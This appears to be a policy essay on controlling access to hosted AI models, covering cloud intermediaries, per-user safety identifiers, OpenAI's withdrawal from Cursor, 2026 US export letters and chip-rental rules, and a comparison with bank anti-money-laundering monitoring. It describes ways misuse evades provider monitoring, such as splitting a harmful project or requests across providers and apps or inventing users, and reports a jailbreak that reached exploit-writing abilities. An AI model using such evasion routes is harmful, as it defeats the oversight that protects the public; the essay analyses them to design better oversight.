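| Directly | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google and Anthropic |

The Bedrock arrangement answers most of the customers' objections, but it makes some misuse harder to find. If someone sends half of a harmful project to Anthropic and the other half to Bedrock, neither company has the whole history. In June, AWS said it might share classifier results with model developers, which could have helped connect the halves. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* no longer mentioned this in November.

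AWS applies a lighter rule to most OpenAI models on Bedrock, keeping only the traffic that classifiers have flagged. If AWS suspects abuse, it e-mails the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. The person responsible may be a user of the customer's app, whom AWS cannot contact directly.

A developer can still have a model withdrawn from a whole cloud. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users because of a US export control order. To block one Bedrock customer, however, Anthropic would need AWS to identify that customer and act.

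### A million users behind one account

A company with a million users looks like one customer to a provider that counts usage by organization. Suppose its users average ten requests a day each, for ten million in total. A user who sends 900 a day accounts for 0.009% of the traffic, which nobody could spot in the company's total. The company, however, could easily see that this person sends 90 times as many requests as the average user.

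App makers are therefore in the best position to limit individual users. OpenAI suggests that they cap each user's usage and consider offering bulk processing and automated social media posting only to people they trust. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that users register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and says that asking for a credit card or ID reduces risk further. App makers don't have to follow this advice, and those that earn more from heavy users have a financial reason to ignore some of it.

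OpenAI offers a "safety identifier", a label that an app attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. Each user should always have the same label, and OpenAI tells developers to make it by hashing the person's username or email address so that it doesn't directly reveal either. For people who aren't logged in, developers can use a label for the session instead. OpenAI recommends these identifiers for products with individual users but doesn't require them.

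OpenAI's enforcement gives app makers a reason to use user identifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organization that doesn't use them can lose access to the affected models because of suspicious activity. If the organization does use them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by a person. These suspensions are temporary, and customers can contact support to end one early.

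For GPT-5, OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. In a clear case it blocks the identifier, which it says it can't currently unblock. If an organization keeps exceeding the risk thresholds, OpenAI warns it and then ends its access, usually after seven days.

Seven days may be too little time to find and fix a policy violation. In the older forum thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer whose app had thousands of users received a single warning for the whole account. The developer hadn't been checking every input with OpenAI's moderation tool, because this slowed the app down, and thought that resolving the problem might take more than 14 days.

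The weakness of identifiers is that OpenAI has to trust the app maker's labels. A blocked user can open a new account under another e-mail address, so OpenAI asks app makers to prevent this. A dishonest app maker could also invent thousands of users and spread its own requests among them, and OpenAI would then block the invented users instead of the app maker. The threat to end the whole organization's access limits this trick, since repeated violations still count against the app maker.

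Routers can pass along user identifiers. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* lets an app label its users, and OpenRouter includes the label in a hashed identity that it sends to the model's provider. If the app sends no label, all its users share one identity, so one person's misuse can get everyone on the app blocked. OpenRouter also lets organizations register and deactivate their users, but deactivating someone doesn't stop that person's requests, so the app has to block those requests itself.

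### One person using three apps

Suppose someone sends 900 requests a day to one OpenAI model, split equally between three apps. A tutoring app buys access directly from OpenAI, a legal app uses Bedrock without labelling its users, and a chat app uses OpenRouter and labels its users. Each app reviews anyone who sends it more than 500 requests a day.

| Company | What it can see | Most it can attribute to this person |
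|---|---|---|
| Each app | Its own user's account and prompts | 300 requests |
| AWS | The legal app's total traffic | None |
| OpenRouter | The chat app's traffic, with a label for each user | 300 requests |
| OpenAI | Requests from the tutoring and chat apps, under two labels | 300 requests under each label |

The person stays below the limit everywhere, although their total is nearly twice the limit. OpenAI receives 600 of the requests but has no reason to connect the two labels. Even if both apps hashed the same e-mail address, OpenRouter's extra hashing would make the labels differ.

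Finding the total would require all three apps to give the same person the same label, OpenRouter to pass it on unchanged, and AWS to report its count. An e-mail address would be a poor basis for the label because the person could use a different one for each app. A phone number would be better, and a verified identity document better still, but requiring documents would mean that three apps that now need only a login had to collect them from all their users.

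Anyone who obtained the labels could recover those users' phone numbers, even if the numbers were hashed. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tries a billion hashes a second can work through all of them in ten seconds. A secret key in the hash would stop everyone except whoever held the key. OpenAI could also tell from the label that the person with the maths homework is the same one who asked about a divorce, even if it never learned their name.

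In a less intrusive version, an independent body would hold the key and receive only daily counts. It would add them up and tell the apps when a label passed a threshold. It could also change the key every month, so nobody could link a person's use over several years.

I doubt even this would be worthwhile for volumes this small. A programmer with a coding assistant could easily send 900 requests a day, so the total is weak evidence of misuse. Linking the text of the requests would be more useful, because it could reveal a harmful project split between the apps, but it would be far more intrusive. Shared labels would make more sense for a few dangerous capabilities, where the provider already checks identities, than for every app that uses a language model.

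### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor

An intermediary can also lose access because of who owns it. Cursor, a popular coding tool, lets programmers choose between several companies' models. In June 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. SpaceX said it was already training a model jointly with Cursor.

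Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* reported that SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access on November 12 and would not give Cursor any future models. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said that its upcoming model, Astra, made it more accountable for how customers used its technology.

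These reasons are plausible, especially since a rival that trains its own coding model would have an obvious use for OpenAI's outputs. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. The analyst firm IDC called model access "a competitive instrument" and argued that the decision strengthened Codex (*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026).

The details fit both explanations. OpenAI let Cursor keep access to existing models for another 76 days, which suggests that it didn't consider them an urgent danger. It said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed so that developers could keep access as long as possible. It withheld Astra immediately, which makes sense for a more dangerous model but also kept OpenAI's best product away from a competitor.

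IDC noted that programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. OpenAI would then have a separate account for each programmer, with its own limits and payment record, instead of one account for all of Cursor. That would make individual misuse easier to trace. It would also make Cursor's customers direct customers of OpenAI, whether or not any of them had broken its rules.

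## Turning company access rules into legal duties

OpenAI could end Cursor's access because its contract allowed it to. A government needs a legal power over a provider to make it identify, limit or refuse a customer. In 2026 the US Commerce Department tried two such powers. It sent Anthropic private letters about two named models in June and published a general rule about renting out advanced chips in November.

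### The June 2026 letters

On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government when releasing advanced models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported.

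The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that a particular export requires a licence. The department doesn't have to publish these letters, and according to National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

Public reports traced the letter to a US company that had told senior officials about a jailbreak. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards and gained access to abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold, such as writing working exploits. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new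 model deployments" (LBC, 2026). That is only a slight exaggeration if the standard ruled out any model in which someone finds a jailbreak.

Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On June 26, Lutnick signed a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to a set of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned with extra safeguards on July 1, after a 19-day absence. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Anthropic still hadn't learned the reason for the restrictions.

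Another developer accepted a similar limit without receiving a licence order. It announced on June 26 that it had shown the government what its next models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing the models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks. Mayer Brown doesn't name the company, but it was probably OpenAI, which, according to National Law Review, accepted US government approval rights over certain customers.

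### Switching access off and choosing whom to exclude

The June case shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours. It couldn't have done the same to a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Whether a government can cut off only the people it is worried about remains unproven.

The letter depended on citizenship, which providers mostly don't know. Suppose that one employee in 20 at American firms is a foreign national, and that they are spread evenly. A firm with 20 employees then has a

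1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of employing at least one. Anthropic would therefore have had to find out who was using the model inside most of its business customers, including small ones. Even the customers may not have known, because a model's input can come from an internal tool or an automated agent that combines several people's work.

The June 26 exemption was easier to apply because Mythos 5 went only to organizations that Anthropic had vetted, so the government could approve them as a group. As a result, the version with fewer safeguards came back five days before the public version. The second letter avoided the citizenship problem by letting the partners' foreign employees use the model too.

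The case also leaves the legal question open. The department relied partly on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. In June the department also treated access through an API as an export, although it had stated in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code.

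Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly authorize the department to regulate remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters doubted whether existing law was enough. Anthropic complied with the order the same evening it was issued, so the order took full effect long before any court could rule on it.

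### The November rule on rented chips

US rules already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but many rented the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology in China, estimates that these rentals supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, addressed them in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 of that year.

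Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

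1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

and it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. National Law Review (2026) made the same conversion for newer chips.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is fairly low. An earlier rule, which the department repealed without ever enforcing, would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, told ChinaTalk that companies use thousands of chips or more to train or run frontier models.

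The supplier must be able to show how the data centre checks who its customers are, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the department presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping the chips. A supplier can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in these regulations includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

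If a data centre buys its chips lawfully but later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, the department treats the rental as a new transfer that requires a licence. Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

The rule governs rented compute and does not make an API call subject to a licence. Its threshold would also be a poor measure of API use. Suppose that 758 H100s generate text at 5% of their peak speed, with a model the size of Mistral Large 4. They would produce about

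0.05 × 1.5 × 10¹⁸ / (2 × 49 billion) ≈ 765,000 tokens per second,

or 2 trillion in 30 days. That is 200 times as many output tokens as Anthropic's $200,000 cap buys. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the 29 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would take this cluster about ten and a half hours. A distiller could collect a very valuable set of answers without coming close to such a threshold.

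The rule's preamble also covers a data centre whose customer is "providing" AI models to a restricted company, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Suppose a Singaporean firm rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells a company in Beijing access to a model running on them. "Providing" could mean only giving the Beijing company a copy of the model, or it could include answering its API calls. On the broader reading, the data centre and its chip supplier would have to take those calls into account, though whether the rule applied would still depend on the amount of computing power behind them.

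The rule does not apply to chips in the United States. McGuire called this a "huge loophole" and predicted that Chinese companies would move their rentals from Malaysia to northern Virginia. For the same reason, the rule does not affect a model that a provider runs in an American data centre for customers in China.

The rule was in force as of early December 2026, although the department was accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies had until February 17 to obtain a licence, and a pending application would not be enough. The department says it will consider applications case by case.

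The November rule is a clear improvement on the June letters because companies can read it, calculate whether it applies to them and apply for a licence. But its legal basis may not be much stronger. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that export controls didn't cover providing computing capacity, and that the Remote Access Security Act still hadn't passed. The department now says a 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies to report their past violations, though some of them presumably relied on its earlier advice.

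### Proposals for identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a broader identification duty. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who bought through foreign resellers, and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement relied on the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identification requirement came from an order he had signed in January 2021. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. It would have applied to data centres inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out, but it would not have barred foreign customers.

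Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US government would set a compute threshold for frontier AI development and adjust it over time. Compute providers would identify customers who reached the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme includes warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, but it does not cover inference.

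The warnings make more sense for training than they would for inference. A training run that reaches the threshold after 100 days at a steady pace gives officials 20 days between the 80% warning and the threshold. If a government limited an API customer to 10 billion output tokens a month, and the customer generated 2 million a minute, they would reach 80% after 67 hours and the limit less than 17 hours later. A provider's software could respond in that time, but a government office closed for the weekend might not.

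*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect AI systems and infrastructure. As record keepers, they would tell policymakers who is using large amounts of compute. As verifiers, they would check what customers are doing, and as enforcers, they would act against customers who break the rules. The paper argues that providers can do much of this without reading confidential data, because they can tell whether a job is training or inference, and how much compute it uses, from information they mostly already have.

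Companies that sell access to finished models already do all of this to some extent for their own purposes. But the privacy argument is weaker for them, because they can usually judge only from the text whether an answer will help a hospital or an attacker. The size and type of a job are good evidence that someone is training a large model, but almost no evidence of whom an answer will help.

A 2025 paper focused more on inference, proposing that cloud companies track customers who spend large amounts on it. This could identify people who run an open-weight model on rented chips, where no API provider can limit or monitor them. But a spending threshold would mostly identify companies with popular products. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, $1 million a month buys 50 billion tokens, enough to give each of an app's million users 50 answers of 1,000 tokens. The list could still be useful if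 the government then asked those companies how they monitor their users.

### Four duties a law could impose

A law could require inference providers to identify customers, keep records, cap usage or cut customers off. Each duty needs a trigger, evidence that a customer meets it, and a way to correct mistakes. The table shows how a legislature could design these duties.

| Duty | Trigger | Evidence | Appeal | Main risk of abuse |
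|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | A request for a dangerous capability or a very large volume | Identity documents, company records and owners | A person reviews the case and can accept other documents | Officials obtain a list of who uses which model |
| Keep records | Every request for usage counts, and serious alerts for text | Account, model, time and tokens | The customer can correct errors, and a court must approve access to text | Officials search for critics or fish for minor offences |
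| Cap | Monthly use above a published level, added up by owner | Audited counts in a common unit | The customer can request a higher limit and get an answer by a deadline | Officials ration AI in favour of firms they like |
| Cut off | A specific, serious breach or a short emergency order | An alert, a review by a person and written reasons | An independent panel decides within days | Officials or companies punish opponents and rivals |

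A duty to identify customers is useful only if providers collect the facts the rest of the law depends on. The November rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, which a provider could check once per organization. The June letter depended on each user's citizenship. Under the letter's test, a provider with 100,000 business customers of 50 employees each would have to check five million people instead of 100,000 companies, and then check each new employee its customers hired. A legislature that wants to exclude foreign military users should probably base the exclusion on ownership, location and purpose, even though users can hide all three.

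A duty to keep records would do the least immediate harm, since nobody loses access when a provider records a token count. The records would also let a regulator check whether the other duties work. The regulator would need its own auditors, because outsiders can't verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens. Storing customers' text requires much stricter rules than storing token counts. A law that made providers store every prompt would undo the arrangements that let customers keep confidential text on their own systems. The law could instead require providers to scan the text and keep the alerts, and to keep the text itself only briefly and only in the riskiest cases. Lawmakers would decide separately whether providers should also report suspicious use to the authorities.

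Caps are the hardest of the four to justify. They do little to prevent harm that a single answer can cause, and customers could avoid them by dividing their use among several companies unless the caps applied to the total. The November rule already has this problem. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, together they use 15.8 million TPP, but each is far below 12 million. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule doesn't make clear whether to combine their use. For API use, a legislature could limit caps to a specific purpose, such as slowing bulk extraction of a few models, and exempt companies that show who their users are.

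Customers need the strongest protections against cut-offs because a company whose product depends on a model may not survive a long cut-off made by mistake. An emergency order could expire after three days unless the government gave written reasons to an independent panel. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its first letter by June 15. If some of the evidence were too sensitive to publish, the panel could review it in private and the customer could get at least a summary.

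The government should also consider whether to restrict a capability instead of a group of people. Fable 5 came back with extra safeguards, and jailbreaks are as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The best defence of the June letter is that officials didn't trust the safeguards, so an order that only blocked cybersecurity requests would have relied on something they thought had failed. That could justify switching the model off until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, but it is a much weaker reason for letting Americans keep using the model.

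### Leaving enforcement to companies

Companies have to do most of this work whatever the law says, because they hold the accounts and the logs. They can also act faster than an inspector, who could not have disabled two models worldwide on a Friday night. A provider knows how its models behave and what ordinary use looks like, so it can tell a new attack from a popular new product better than an official who sees only a number.

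A provider loses revenue when it cuts off a customer and may gain some when it cuts off a competitor. A legal duty could make providers less willing to ignore serious misuse to keep a customer, since they would risk a penalty. It could also make it easier to cut off a rival by giving them a respectable reason to do so. People who report problems can have a similar conflict of interest. According to public reports, a US company's complaint led to the June shutdown, but Mayer Brown's account doesn't name the company. If it competed with Anthropic, a panel reviewing the order should have known that.

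Penalties can also make companies too cautious. Suppose a chip supplier would earn $1 million from a sale but faces a $50 million penalty for supplying a prohibited data centre. It should refuse the sale if it thinks the chance of a prohibited use is above about 2%. Most of the customers it refuses near that level will be innocent. The supplier has no reason to consider their losses, so the law would have to give it one, for example by protecting a company that made a proper check and was wrong.

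Duties can also spread through private contracts. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten advises companies affected by the November rule to ban restricted uses and resale in their contracts, and to reserve rights to audit, suspend and terminate customers. These terms may work better than government inspections. But a customer who loses service under them has a dispute with the data centre, even if the data centre acted out of fear of the government, and the government never has to explain itself.

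The limited preview that the other developer agreed to in June has the same problem. A licence order can be challenged in court, as Legion LegalTech's lawsuit shows, but a request to a willing company may leave an excluded customer with no official decision to challenge. Cooperation is often faster and less heavy-handed than an order. But if the government has a say in choosing the customers, it should publish the criteria, and the company should tell rejected customers that the government was involved.

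The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes the lack of stated reasons more serious. On February 27, 2026, the president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A court temporarily blocked parts of these actions a month later. Neither the company nor its customers can easily tell a security decision from a political one when the government uses an unpublished letter to restrict a company it is already fighting. There is no proof that the June letter was retaliation, and the reported jailbreak is a plausible reason for it.

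### Customers in other countries

Foreign customers have less protection than American ones because they can't vote for the government that controls their access. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the ...", it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies.

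For most countries, China is the only alternative to the United States as a source of frontier AI. National Law Review puts the two countries' combined share of frontier AI computing power at about 90%, and reports that many national AI projects use American or Chinese models as their base. Chinese models are good enough to be a real alternative. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Z.ai publishes the weights, so a foreign company can run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where the United States cannot cut off access. A company with ties to the United States may still face legal risks from using Chinese models.

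Chinese models already accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter in mid-2026. That share is weak evidence of the June shutdown's effect, since OpenRouter's customers may choose these models mainly for their price. But a bank in Paris that has to plan for a sudden shutdown has good reason to keep a downloadable model ready, and no provider's controls would apply to its use of that model.

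The United States could reduce this incentive by promising allied countries notice and a hearing before it restricts ordinary commercial use, except in emergencies. Providers can help by keeping an older model available as a fallback, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. A customer that had tested its product on both models could have kept working through the 19 days, though perhaps with worse results.

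## How banks monitor transactions for money laundering

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that they look lawful. A drug dealer might deposit cash in a restaurant's account as takings, then send it to a company abroad as payment for goods that never existed. Since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks have had to keep records on their customers and report some transactions to the government. Each bank usually sees only its own part of a scheme, so it has to report what looks suspicious and leave the police to prove the crime.

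### From a new account to a police search

The process starts with customer due diligence. When a company opens its first account, the bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. If a company has five equal owners, none of them reaches the threshold, so the bank only has to identify the person in charge. As National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains, the bank verifies these people's identities, but it can take the customer's word that they own the company unless it has reason to doubt the claim.

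The bank also works out how the customer is likely to use the account and assigns a risk rating that guides its later monitoring. A dentist with local patients would normally get a low rating, while a business that wires money abroad for strangers would normally get a high one.

Monitoring software then checks transactions against a set of rules. One rule might produce an alert when an account receives more than $50,000 in a week and sends 90% of it on within two days. Investigators can easily see why such a rule flagged somebody, but it would also flag a lawyer who holds clients' money for house purchases. Newer models combine many signals, such as the customer's device, links to other accounts and the behaviour of similar customers. They can find patterns that no single rule describes, but their alerts are harder to explain. Alerts can also come from bank staff or from news reports about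 a customer.

An investigator reviews the alert and decides whether the bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must report transactions totaling $5,000 or more if, for example, it suspects that the customer designed them to evade FinCEN's reporting rules. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting facts that may require a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Filing a report doesn't stop the payment, so the money may already have been moved by then.

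FinCEN puts the reports in a database that 464 agencies can search directly, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A detective who looks up a name may find a report that a bank in another state filed years earlier. Nobody has to investigate a report when it arrives, and most of its value may come from searches like this one.

### Cash reports and structuring

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. It adds the day's transactions together, so two deposits of $6,000 require a report. The bank files this report whether or not it suspects anything.

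A fixed threshold is easy to avoid. Someone with $45,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 on each of five days. Doing this to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is a crime under US law even if the person earned the cash lawfully. FinCEN's definition covers cash transactions of any size, at one or several banks, on one or several days.

Banks often find it hard to establish why a customer makes deposits just under $10,000, because a grocer who takes in $9,000 a day does the same. In October 2025, FinCEN told banks that they don't have to report transactions merely for being close to $10,000. Banks can also miss a suspicious pattern when somebody spreads deposits across five banks, because each bank sees only one unremarkable deposit.

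Lowering the threshold makes splitting more work. Under an order that FinCEN reissued in September 2026, money transmitters, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026)). Splitting $45,000 into amounts below that takes at least 46 transactions instead of five. The order also produces reports on many people cashing pay cheques, which is a good reason to limit it to places where the government expects cartels to move cash.

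### Legal protection, secrecy and sharing

Federal law protects banks from customer lawsuits over the reports they file. Without this protection, banks would have good reason not to file them, because most suspicions never lead to a conviction and a customer who lost a contract over a report might sue.

The bank must not reveal to the customer that a suspicious activity report exists. A warning could help a suspect hide evidence, deter banks from reporting, or put bank employees in danger. But the underlying facts aren't secret. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other regulators, says that a bank can ask where money came from or tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. A customer may guess from this that the bank has filed a report. But an innocent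 customer can't read or correct the report, and police can find it for years afterwards.

Two arrangements help when a launderer uses several banks. The police can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for people reasonably suspected of laundering or terrorism. They made 1,065 such requests in fiscal year 2025, covering 6,883 subjects, and received more than 64,000 positive responses. Banks can also share information with each other voluntarily. Over 7,200 institutions have registered to do this, but only about 65,000 (1.4%) of that year's 4.8 million suspicious activity reports mentioned it. Sharing may also have contributed to reports that didn't mention it. After FinCEN updated its guidance in June 2026, the FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, encouraged more banks to take part.

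A bank that fails in these duties can face large penalties. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, which was FinCEN's largest penalty against a securities broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). It was FinCEN's second action against the firm.

### Correspondent banking

Suppose a small bank in Portugal has a customer who needs to pay a supplier in dollars. The bank has no American branch, so it sends the payment through an account it keeps with a bank in New York, known as its correspondent. The New York bank sees the amount and the names in the payment message, but it has never checked the customer's identity and can't see the rest of the customer's account.

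The New York bank therefore has to judge the Portuguese bank. US rules require it to assess the risk of a foreign bank's account and forbid it from serving shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. It can question or refuse individual payments. If it loses confidence in the Portuguese bank, it can close the account, but that cuts off every customer whose payments go through the account. The Portuguese bank may also handle payments for still smaller banks, which puts the New York bank two steps away from the person sending the money.

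This system depends on honest answers from the foreign bank. In December 2022, Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, pleaded guilty in the United States to defrauding American banks. Prosecutors said its Estonian branch had sent $160 billion through those banks for customers from outside Estonia, while Danske misled the banks about those customers and its own controls. The American banks could monitor the payments, but much of the information needed to interpret them was in Estonia.

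### What the numbers can and can't show

The best figures on alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Government figures cover what happens after filing.

| Measure | Figure | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
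| Suspicious activity reports, fiscal 2025 | 4.8 million | How many described a real crime |
| Cash transaction reports, fiscal 2025 | 21.5 million | How many helped anyone |
| Alerts per suspicious activity report, 19 banks, 2017 | About 25 | How much crime produced no alert |
| Reports that police followed up with the bank, 2017 | Median of 4% | Use by police who didn't contact the bank |
| Database searches, fiscal 2025 | 63.9 million | Whether the searcher found anything useful |
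| Tax agency criminal cases that began with a bank or cash report, fiscal 2025 | 11.7% | How many would have started anyway |

If the 4% follow-up rate held for all 19 banks, the police would have contacted a bank about one alert in 625. The share of alerts they use must be higher, because they can read a report without contacting the bank. The 4% figure comes only from banks that recorded such inquiries.

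Evidence from investigators is more favourable. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), an audit for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal agencies and found that more than 72% had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often finding them useful for identifying new subjects. GAO also thought that some agencies without direct access to the database might be weakening their own cases by using the reports too little.

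In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax agency's criminal investigators involved a main subject with at least one report on file. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a report, which suggests that reports more often support a case than start one. The 88.6% figure may overstate that support, because two-thirds of the cases had a subject with a cash report, and any busy cash business will have some. At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a report, compared with 15.1% for international terrorism.

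FinCEN also surveyed users of the data, and 91% of about 1,400 respondents found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. It warned that a low response rate might make the results less useful. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that police who get information free will naturally say they value it. Cato also argues that the searches should require a warrant. The survey can't show whether the same money would have prevented more crime if spent elsewhere.

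The 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people on this work. That is $3,750 for each of their 640,000 suspicious activity reports, though the money also pays for due diligence and cash reports. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a later survey of 15 large banks that put the time per report at 21.41 hours, more than ten times FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. At 2,000 working hours a year, 640,000 reports would take about 6,900 people by the survey's figure and 630 by FinCEN's. The survey's figure fits a workforce of 14,000 better, so FinCEN's estimate probably leaves out much of the work that leads up to a report.

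In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seize or freeze less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The estimate is old and depends on a guess at how much money criminals hide. FinCEN and its partners intercept a much larger share of stolen money when victims report it quickly. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN's rapid response programme received reports of $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze half of that. In these cases, a victim already knows about the crime and wants the money back, which isn't true of most drug money.

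None of these figures measures deterrence. Monitoring might discourage people from crimes whose proceeds they couldn't easily spend, or it might lead them to use cash or cryptocurrency instead. The effect is hard to test by comparing similar countries with and without monitoring, because nearly every country now requires it. A seizure rate of 0.2% therefore doesn't prove that the system fails, but its defenders can't assume that it deters enough crime to compensate for the low rate.

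### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and to violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. It agreed to pay several authorities a total of about $3 billion. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, nearly all it collected in penalties that fiscal year.

TD had the usual compliance staff, written policies and monitoring software. But according to the Justice Department, the software did not examine domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and several other kinds of transaction. This left 92% of the bank's transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives had insisted that budgets stay flat while the business and its risks grew.

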